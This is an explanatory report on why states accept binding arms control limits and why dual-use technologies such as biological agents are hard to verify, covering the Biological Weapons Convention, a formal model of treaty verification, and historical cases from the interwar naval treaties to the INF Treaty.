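# Arms control treaties for dual-use technology: why states accept binding limits, and why the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to enforce

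## What is a binding arms control treaty, and what makes a technology dual-use?

An arms control treaty is a written agreement in which states that might one day fight each other accept limits on having, testing, deploying or using weapons. The usual definition of arms control dates from 1961, when the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described it as cooperation on military matters between states that might become enemies, meant to make war less likely. The other two aims, in their account, were to make any war that did occur less destructive and to make preparing for war cheaper. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book on when rivals sign such agreements, points out that this definition specifies the purpose of an agreement but not its content. It therefore covers bargains between equals, the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War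 imposed on Germany, and agreements between allies, who may later become enemies. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since the first identifiable one in 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars states have fought in that time.

States often restrain themselves without a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the alternatives: customary law, which develops from what states do over time; declarations without legal force; and tacit understandings. In a treaty, unlike a declaration or tacit understanding, each party formally accepts a legal duty, in words the others can hold it to.

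Treaties also differ in what they limit. Some ban a weapon outright. This report's main example is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, transfer or use disease-causing organisms and toxins as weapons. It entered into force on 26 March 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

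A numerical cap keeps a weapon legal but limits how many each side may have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships, and its signatories mainly wanted to avoid paying for a naval arms race. A limit on use doesn't restrict how many weapons a state may have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so a state could stockpile anthrax without violating it. Half a century later, the BWC banned stockpiles too. That ban is harder to verify than a ban on use because a stockpile can be hidden in an ordinary building, whereas an attack leaves victims.

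### From negotiation to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on how a treaty begins, changes and ends. Many of these rules are defaults that negotiators can replace with different terms in their own treaty.

Work on a treaty usually starts long before formal negotiation. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, drew on 21 interviews with negotiators, diplomats and other experts, and found that officials often spend years or even decades on definitions and ways to verify compliance before political conditions allow negotiations to begin. Once talks start, small groups do most of the bargaining. The chair often decides who sits in each group and puts together the final text. The participating states then adopt the text unanimously or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule.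 Adoption does not by itself make the treaty binding on any state.

Signing a treaty binds a state to very little if the treaty also requires ratification, as the BWC does. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this kind of signature as a way to authenticate the text and show willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Signing does immediately oblige the state not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, at least until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

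A signatory consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. A government often needs its parliament's approval first. It then deposits a formal document with the government or organisation the treaty names as depositary, which for the BWC is Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A state that never signed can usually accede instead, which has the same legal effect in one step. A state that has ratified or acceded is called a state party. A state can remain a signatory for decades without becoming a party. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria signed the BWC before it took effect in 1975, and according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), none has ratified it. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor acceded.

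A treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. The treaty normally sets the date or condition for this. If it sets neither, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force almost three years later. For a state that joins after that point, the duties normally start on the day it consents.

The next step is domestic legislation. A treaty like the BWC binds states but does not by itself make anything a crime for a company or a scientist, and UNODA concludes that every party to the BWC has to adopt national measures to implement it. The IAEA glossary describes the interval between signature and ratification as the time to pass such laws, though a state can ratify without having done so. Under the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A state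 that never passes the necessary laws can therefore be in breach of the treaty even if its laboratories break no domestic law.

Amending a treaty also requires consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the others remain bound by the original text. Similarly, an amendment to the BWC takes effect once a majority of parties have accepted it, but only for the states that have done so. A majority could therefore adopt stricter rules for itself but could not impose them on the states it was most worried about.

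Whether a state may withdraw from a treaty depends mainly on the treaty's text. If the text does not mention withdrawal, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give twelve months' notice. The BWC lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests at risk, and no court has to agree. Withdrawal ends the party's duties under the treaty from then on, but it does not excuse earlier breaches or cancel the state's duties under other rules of international law.

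### Consent, and what stands behind it

Consent is central to all these stages. A treaty binds only the states that have accepted it, and under the modern rule it is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Once a state has consented, it must carry out the treaty in good faith.

There are two qualifications. A rule that starts life in a treaty can harden into customary law and so bind states that never joined. The UN Security Council can also impose duties directly. Its Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires states to adopt and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chad has that duty even though it has never joined the BWC. (One can say that consent is still at the bottom of this, since Chad accepted the Security Council's powers when it joined the United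 Nations.)

No world police force enforces treaties, and international courts can generally hear a case only if the states involved have consented. When one party breaks a treaty, the law mostly just permits the others to respond. After a serious breach, they can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. A party that the breach has hit especially hard can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a secret arsenal might, any of the other parties can suspend its own obligations. This remedy is awkward for a ban on germ weapons, because it releases the victims from their own promise not to have them.

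In practice, states rely more on sanctions, public accusation and diplomacy, and whether these work has little to do with how a treaty is drafted. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2019) finds that success in settling compliance disputes often depends more on politics than on technical matters. According to the paper, the most important factor is whether the parties still see arms control as a way to protect their own security. A binding treaty therefore creates a legal duty to comply but doesn't guarantee that anyone will enforce it.

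### One breach, followed from start to finish

Verification and enforcement are separate parts of what happens after a state signs a treaty, though people often use the terms loosely for all of it. To see the difference, suppose a private laboratory in a BWC member state starts growing far more anthrax bacteria than its vaccine research could need.

Monitoring means collecting information about what is happening. A foreign intelligence service might notice the laboratory's equipment orders, or a satellite might photograph a new building. BWC parties are also asked to submit a yearly declaration by 15 April, covering high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, among other things. The laboratory may be missing from a declaration that should include it. Some other treaties go much further and provide for on-site inspections. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter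 of an online course on arms control, distinguishes between baseline inspections, which record what is initially at a site, routine inspections, which follow a schedule, and challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion.

Someone must still judge whether that information shows a breach of the treaty, and this judgement is called verification. It is hard in this case because growing anthrax bacteria is legal under the BWC if the purpose is peaceful. The treaty forbids holding an agent if its kind or amount has "no justification" in medicine, protection or other peaceful work, so somebody has to decide how much is too much for a vaccine project. They also have to decide whether the company acted alone or the government is using it to hide a weapons programme. The government will probably dispute whatever the others conclude, and UNIDIR's handbook on verification and compliance treats settling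 such disputes as a separate task from monitoring and from deciding whether a party has complied.

Enforcement means imposing consequences on the violator. Other governments can cut off trade, publish their evidence or ask the Security Council to investigate. These measures put pressure on the state, but normally only the government of the country where a laboratory is located can bring the laboratory's director to trial.

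Whether it can do so depends on national implementation, meaning the laws, agencies and inspections by which a state applies a treaty on its own territory. The BWC requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent such work within its jurisdiction, but leaves the details to each state. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, its counterpart for poison gas and similar weapons, it does not require a state to set up a national authority; its parties have only encouraged one another to name a contact point. If the country in this example has a law against making biological weapons and an agency with the right to enter laboratories, its own inspectors may well find the bacteria before any foreign satellite does. If it has neither, the police may have no offence to charge the director with. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two biosecurity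 specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that the convention's effectiveness has always depended on national implementation as well as on its text.

A treaty's enforcement gap is the difference between what it forbids and what can be detected and punished. As the example shows, a gap can exist between states and another inside each state, and closing the first does not close the second. Foreign governments could be certain about the anthrax and still have no way to reach the people who grew it.

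### What "dual-use" means

The anthrax case is difficult largely because the laboratory needs no special weapons equipment. A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. A fermenter, for example, is a tank that keeps microbes warm and fed while they multiply. Drug companies use fermenters to make vaccines and insulin, but the same tank can grow bacteria for a weapon. A nuclear reactor produces electricity, but it also turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which a state can separate out and use in a bomb. The same advanced computer chip can help train an AI model to read medical scans or to pick out targets in drone footage, depending only on the data and software.

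A treaty can ban landmines with little effect on civilian life because hardly anyone outside an army has a use for them. Banning fermenters would mean giving up medicines, so negotiators have to base the rule on something else, such as the purpose of the work, the quantity of material or the identity of the user. The BWC relies mainly on purpose, which cannot be observed directly. Some dual-use technologies are easier to regulate than others, because their military use is easier to detect or the civilian economy depends on them less.

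AI has revived interest in these problems partly because it bears directly on biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an independent observer, records that at talks on strengthening the BWC in August 2026, the chair pointed to recent accounts of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. AI is also a dual-use technology that governments may want to limit in its own right. Sceptics cited by CNAS expect it to be exceptionally hard to control because it is general-purpose and is developed in the civilian sector.

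## Why would a sovereign state agree to limit its own weapons?

A sovereign state has a self-interested reason to limit its own weapons, because it gets a limit on its rival's weapons in exchange and both save money. Rivals in an arms race spend heavily and often end up no safer than when they began. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2% of world output. If both sides build up and the balance of power hardly changes, they could have agreed to keep the old balance and spent the money on something else. By this logic treaties should be common, yet states mostly arm without agreed limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why.

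Fear of cheating is the obvious explanation for why states refuse to limit their weapons, but it may be incomplete. A government can show a rival that a missile factory is empty more easily than it can show how determined it is. If inspectors would catch any cheating immediately, neither side has to trust the other or believe that its intentions are peaceful. The main question is therefore why governments so often refuse to let inspectors in.

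### A model of the bargain

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states, A and B, that repeatedly renegotiate how to divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes some costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions, or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to spend money on a new weapon. The attempt may fail, but if it succeeds, everyone finds out at once, because B wants to use the weapon as a bargaining chip. From then on, A has to offer B more.

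Without a treaty, A offers B the least B would accept, so B has good reason to arm and demand a better share. A expects this and either tolerates it or takes its costly action. Both outcomes waste resources. B also keeps its territory closed to A's inspectors, because openness would show A how to defeat it. As Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix, B is not doing this to hide its weapons programme, which A already assumes exists.

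Under a treaty, B promises not to arm and A promises B a larger share than it would otherwise offer. The money they save pays for this. B's temptation is to take the larger share and arm in secret anyway. If A relies only on its own spies and satellites to watch B, a workable treaty exists only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where:

- δ (delta) is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. At 0.9, a gain next period is worth 90% of the same gain now.
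- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret work gives B the weapon.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects the work in a period when it hasn't yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what peace without arming is worth to the two states together, minus what they would get together if the treaty collapsed.
- k is what one period of secret work costs B.
- W is what B can expect once it has the weapon.
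- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the treaty ends.

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain from one period of cheating, after paying for it. The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose. A finds out about the cheating either because the weapon works, which happens with probability λ, or because A spots the work before it succeeds, which happens with probability τ(1 − λ). In both cases B loses its reward for complying, which is at most S.

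For example, let one unit be the value of controlling everything in dispute for one period, and set δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 6. B's gain from cheating for one period is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 = 0.44, and its expected loss is 0.9 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) = 0.18 + 1.62τ. The loss is at least as big as the gain if τ is at least 0.26/1.62, so A needs about a 16% chance of detecting secret work in each period.

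If B's engineers improve and arming succeeds twice as fast (λ = 0.2), with everything else fixed, the gain from cheating rises to 0.98, while the loss is 0.36 + 1.44τ. A then needs a detection rate of about 43%. These numbers are illustrative, and in the full model S and V would also change with λ.

A detection rate of 16% per period is enough to deter B because B will probably need several periods to get its weapon, and A has a chance to catch it in each one. If B cheated in every period until A caught it, it would still get the weapon first about 41% of the time. The treaty holds anyway because it only has to make cheating unprofitable on average.

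The inequality also helps to explain which limits are easiest to agree on. A state with an advanced nuclear industry has a high λ, so banning it from building a bomb requires close monitoring. A cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few secret warheads matter much less to a state that already has a hundred. τ falls if the weapon looks like something civilians use, which is one reason dual-use technology is so hard to limit. A bigger surplus lowers the detection rate a treaty needs. In the slow-arming example, doubling S to 4 would cut the rate A needs from 16% to about 2.5%.

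### Why inspections can wreck a treaty

Suppose that, in the example, A's satellites detect secret work 20% of the time. That rate is enough if B arms slowly but much too low if B arms quickly. B could make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if the inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon was. B would lose nothing by admitting them, and it would get a share of the surplus.

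Real inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn about the base's layout and defences, and A could use this in an attack or in planning its own build-up. Monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off.

The trade-off limits how much inspection B can safely accept. Beyond that limit, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the treaty. To stay in the treaty, A must get at least as much as it could by attacking or arming with the inspectors' information, and B must get at least as much as it could by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If those amounts add up to more than there is to share, no offer can keep both states in the treaty. For example, if B can safely allow only enough access for a 35% detection rate and A needs 43%, they will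 fail to agree, even though both would gain from a treaty that each could rely on the other to keep.

How much inspections threaten a state's security depends partly on what the treaty limits. A ban on making plutonium or enriched uranium requires inspections of reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require inspections of many military bases, because the work is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. The risk also depends on what else is at the site, and it is small if civilian firms own the plants and a free press already reports on most of the country's affairs. Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off between verification and security to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly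 tested explosives for a bomb. They attribute Iraq's resistance to weapons inspectors in the 1990s to fear that inspections would compromise its security.

A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would in principle avoid the problem. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side's spies couldn't get into it.

### Battleships, but not aircraft or armies

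Between the world wars the great powers tried to limit ships, aircraft and armies, and succeeded only with ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and neither provided for inspections. Governments thought they could do without them because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where a spy or a newspaper reporter could see it. The British Admiralty, which ran the navy, considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. A navy could hide a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter much.

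Armies and air forces were different because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from men who had already trained, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied teams had monitored German forces, including the line between civil and military aviation, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked.

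But Britain wouldn't accept the same treatment itself. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. In 1925 Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise. (Britain was afraid of losing a friend's confidence, whereas the danger in the model is that the inspecting state itself attacks or arms.) The United States had the more straightforward fear that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

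A rival explanation is that governments tried to limit offensive weapons but not defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the British and American records they searched. They also cite the historian E. H. Carr, who noted that in later negotiations each state described the weapons it relied on most as defensive. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, gives more weight to such motives. He argues that the Washington treaty limited battleships and fortified bases to make attack harder in the Pacific, and that Britain and the United States also used it to gain an advantage by holding Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of theirs. The two accounts are compatible, since states may well have wanted naval limits for Maurer's reasons and got them because ships are hard to hide.

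### How the superpowers came to accept inspectors

The American and Soviet governments understood the trade-off early. In 1951 the CIA wrote that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would carry a greater "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". For most of the Cold War the two sides therefore agreed only on limits they could check from outside. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately didn't want the inspections either. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, after both sides had satellites good enough to verify compliance. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

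Coe and Vaynman treat this as a test of their theory, and it fits. But the test isn't clean, because the balance of weapons had also changed. They acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify. It eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, many of which were on mobile launchers that could move at night to avoid satellites. In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union saw as a licence to spy. American officials gradually realised that the rule would also apply to their own stealth-aircraft and radar plants, and the CIA suggested dropping on-site inspections altogether. Critics in Washington called the inspection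 demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors demand to visit a breakfast-cereal factory. American negotiators had sometimes proposed inspections they would never have accepted, confident that Moscow would refuse.

During the second round, from 1985 to 1987, engineers found a way to inspect missiles that revealed less about them. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages. The Americans developed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could measure the second stage of a missile inside its closed canister, which was enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 and revealed very little else. The two governments also agreed to permanent monitoring at one factory in each country and several kinds of inspection at other declared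 sites.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that they had less to lose from inspections than they had thought. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspecting conventional forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and that inspections would barely change the balance of power. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more access than the Americans wanted.

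I would expect a good theory of arms control to fit both episodes, and this one does, but the interwar evidence is stronger.

The effect of visibility is fairly easy to see in the 1920s and 1930s, because the same governments were bargaining over ships, aircraft and armies at the same time. It is harder to see in the INF talks, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds. He may have decided that inspections were harmless because he already wanted a treaty.

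### Upheaval as an opening

The central argument of Vaynman's 2026 book is that political upheaval in a rival state, such as that change of leadership, makes agreements more likely, even when nobody knows whether the upheaval is good news. Any such upheaval, whether a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests, makes other governments less sure that they understand the rival's intentions.

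The effect of this uncertainty depends on prior beliefs. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat on any deal sees no point in negotiating. If a new leader takes over in the rival state and the government's estimate falls to 60%, it still expects cheating, but the chance of a real bargain is now large enough to be worth pursuing. It will insist on intrusive monitoring in case its old view was right. Vaynman calls this "risking".

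In "hedging", by contrast, two states expect each other to show restraint. They can manage with an informal understanding, which spares them the burden of monitoring. When upheaval makes one of them less predictable, they have a reason to write the understanding down and add some light reporting. In the book, Vaynman classes the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan as a hedge and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel as a risk.

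The INF Treaty is the main example of risking. On 10 September 1987, three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had doubts too, and in late 1986 they had written memos about Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran. The two governments still didn't trust each other, but each had become less certain that the other would never cooperate.

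In the dissertation that led to the book, Vaynman compiled agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. But governments change often and arms control agreements are rare, so upheaval can be only a small part of what produces them.

Amy Nelson concludes that growing uncertainty makes agreements extremely hard to reach, which seems to contradict Vaynman. But they are probably discussing different kinds of uncertainty. Nelson is concerned that fast-moving technology and a changing security environment make it hard to know what to limit, while Vaynman writes about uncertainty over whether the other side would keep its word.

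### Why weaker states sign

In a treaty between near-equals, each state accepts limits in exchange for limits on the other. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is more lopsided. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and requires every other party to forgo them. More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons and only nine have them today, so the bargain needs explaining.

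States without nuclear weapons joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they got something in return. The nuclear powers promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations towards their own disarmament, and offered some governments other inducements, such as security guarantees. A country that gives up the bomb also wants to know that its neighbour will give it up too, and a treaty that nearly every country joins can provide that assurance in a way that a private promise to Washington or Moscow can't.

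The remaining part is pressure. Coe and Vaynman argued in an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), that the two superpowers worked together, despite the Cold War, to coerce states that wouldn't join or comply. Both had seen that allies became harder to control once they had their own nuclear weapons. The three parts depend on one another. The superpowers could coerce the holdouts only because most states complied voluntarily, leaving few to coerce, and many of those states complied because they expected the superpowers to deal with the holdouts.

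Historians have questioned parts of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, Leopoldo Nuti attributes more of the cooperation to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the rough nuclear equality that pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. He also thinks non-proliferation gave way whenever it clashed with a larger strategic aim. For example, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the objection aside "for the time being".

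If the NPT depends partly on pressure from the great powers, it should weaken as they lose the ability or the will to apply that pressure. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is already becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* makes a similar point about the three largest nuclear powers, whose rivalry is eroding the cooperation the treaty has relied on.

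### The case against arms control

Some strategists think arms control is a misplaced effort. The best-known statement of their case is Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992), which argues that arms control has never worked and can't. Gray's reasoning was that states that badly want to fight each other won't accept limits that matter, so the only states that accept them are those that don't need them. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) records his shorter version, that arms control "works best when least needed". The BWC might seem to support his argument, since President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons before governments agreed on its text.

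Two recent papers from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a stronger nuclear arsenal, criticise arms control. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) faults Americans for assuming that their opponents share their goals. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) reviews a century of cases and concludes that the United States would probably be safer without the kind of treaties it has usually signed. She argues that democracies keep their promises, while authoritarian governments use treaties to hold back American programmes and break those treaties when convenient.

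She points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its number of strategic warheads after the 1972 agreements, which included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricting missile defences. When the United States left that treaty in 2002, the predicted arms race didn't follow. Instead, the United States and Russia signed an agreement to reduce their strategic forces.

The 2002 example is fair evidence against the view that abandoning a limit always sets off an arms race. The Soviet build-up is weaker evidence. SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, so the build-up could have happened because the treaty was too narrow, without any Soviet cheating. Dodge also says that Germany and Japan exceeded the Washington naval limits, but Germany wasn't a party to that treaty.

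A more basic problem with Gray's argument is that hostility makes a treaty harder to keep but also makes the arms race more expensive, so both sides could save more by stopping it. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't require the two states to like each other or want the same things. Reagan signed the INF Treaty with a country he had called an "evil empire". Relations were already improving by 1987, as Gray could point out, but Reagan's advisers were still arguing about Soviet intentions that September.

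A treaty can be worth signing even if the other side hopes to gain from it. Maurer shows that governments, including that of the United States, have often used arms control to get ahead of their rivals, and that the Nixon administration valued the ABM Treaty partly for this reason. Two states can each sign in the hope of an advantage and both end up better off than in an unrestricted arms race.

The sceptics have a stronger case about punishment. In the model, A ends B's rewards as soon as it detects cheating. Dodge argues that real governments hesitate, because leaders who have staked their reputations on a treaty don't want to tell voters that it has failed. She wants Congress to make administrations spell out the consequences of a violation before a treaty takes effect. In the earlier example, if A detects 43% of B's secret work but acts on only half of what it detects, its effective rate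 is about 21%. That would still deter the slow-arming B but not the fast-arming one.

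## Which dual-use technologies can a treaty limit?

States find a dual-use technology easiest to limit when outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use. This is the clearest pattern in the evidence on 24 weapon technologies that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assembled in *Dual Use Deception*. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, and modern treaties have limited many of them, so the label alone is a poor predictor of whether a treaty can limit a technology. Vaynman and Volpe instead rate technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration.

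Distinguishability affects how much monitoring a treaty needs, and integration affects how much monitoring a state can safely accept. These are the two sides of the transparency–security trade-off. If a technology does badly on both scales, a treaty needs a lot of monitoring but states can safely accept little, so negotiators can find almost no terms that both sides would accept.

### Two scales and four cells

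Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It has four attributes:

- Physical characteristics. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, but a flask of bacteria looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it.
- Development pathway. The military and civilian versions may need separate equipment and methods, or the same ones. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.
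- Deployment pattern. In the 1970s civilian rockets stood on open launch pads at well-known sites, while nuclear missiles sat in underground silos at remote ones.
- Speed of conversion. The longer a state needs to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

When the four conflict, Vaynman and Volpe weigh them against each other and give the technology an overall grade of high or low.

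Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, meaning the range and depth of those uses, and marginal cost, meaning the cost of making and fielding one more unit. Small drones are highly integrated because they are cheap and have hundreds of uses. Nuclear technology is expensive, has few uses and mostly stays on its own guarded sites, so its integration is low regardless of how important nuclear weapons are in war.

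Suppose a treaty banned armed drones but allowed all others. Inspectors in a civilian drone factory could check that nobody was fitting weapons, but they would also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, find weak points in other models that share the same parts, and perhaps learn the design of a valuable power system. By contrast, inspectors at an enrichment plant learn a lot about a country's ability to make bomb fuel but very little about its tanks. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting military secrets and nearly as much about protecting economic ones, and they grade integration separately for each.

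Combining the two scales gives four cells, each with its own obstacle to a treaty. The last column shows how many cases, which Vaynman and Volpe call episodes, fall in each cell.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Predicted obstacle | What states should be able to agree on | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Little or none from the technology itself | Limits with almost any kind of monitoring | 2 |
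| Low | Low | Detecting violations | Narrow limits, usually with intrusive inspections | 6 |
| High | High | Exposing secrets to inspectors | Limits that states check with their own intelligence or with restricted inspections | 16 |
| Low | High | Both at once | Almost nothing (the "dead zone") | 5 |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have fielded as a weapon, or as a platform for one, in the modern era. They found 24. Five of those (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space systems) changed enough to need two entries each, which makes 29 episodes. They checked that the list included everything limited by arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, using the full texts of all those agreements, and used histories of failed talks to find deals that were never made. They rated 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate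 support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

A tally of their results is more informative than those ratings. All 18 episodes with high distinguishability produced at least one agreement, compared with four of the 11 with low distinguishability. For the distinguishable technologies, integration affected how states checked compliance but not whether they reached an agreement. They used their own intelligence to monitor limits on warships, machine guns and explosives, and allowed restricted inspections for aircraft and armoured vehicles. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

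The tally sets a low bar for success, though, because it requires only that some states were willing to sign a limit on some military use of the technology. A cap on artillery in one border zone is enough to count as an artillery agreement, and in three of the 18 episodes, victors imposed the agreements on a defeated country.

### Rockets became easier to limit

Detection was at first the obstacle to limiting long-range rockets by treaty, but later there was almost no obstacle. In the early space age, a space rocket was often a missile with a different payload. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified R-7 intercontinental missile, and the United States put early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space facilities, but it reported that the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites.

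This made the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964 much more intrusive, because it had to cover civilian rockets too. Each side would have declared the factories that made space boosters, announced its production plans and given notice of every launch, and foreign observers would have examined the rocket beforehand. Each side would also have explained what every booster was for, so that neither could stockpile boosters and later convert them into missiles. Time reported the Communist side's objection that Western inspectors would be "NATO spies", and the talks failed.

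Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket became less alike. Missiles were moved into hardened silos, and later onto mobile launchers, and increasingly used solid fuel so that crews could fire them at short notice. Space rockets got bigger, kept using liquid fuel and needed days of preparation at well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. They attributed this to changes in Soviet engineering and gave little credit to better satellites. By the time of the SALT talks, the United States had stopped demanding inspections.

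Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to improvements in satellites. Vaynman and Volpe respond that the difference between the rockets emerged independently of those improvements, and the 1971 estimate is good evidence for that. But a silo helps only if an observer can see it, so the treaty probably needed both the difference between the rockets and the better satellites.

Neither change deals with the balance of power, which a freeze would have kept in America's favour. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their appendix that Moscow wanted to avoid limits in an area where it expected to catch up. The Soviet Union had earlier rejected a halt to making nuclear bomb material until its own stockpile had caught up, according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, a collection of declassified documents. Moscow might well have refused the freeze even if every missile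 had been easy to identify.

Washington's private reluctance doesn't fit the theory perfectly either. One worry in 1964 was that inspections to verify a ban on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, "might disclose sensitive US information". The theory expects this problem with widely used technology, but long-range rockets were a niche technology.

Space rockets could again become harder to distinguish from missiles. Iran tested a solid-fuelled satellite rocket in 2022, and both Iran and China have launched satellites from mobile launchers. Observers can still tell space launches from missile launches, but a treaty with those countries would have a weaker distinction to rely on than SALT did.

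### Space systems became harder to limit

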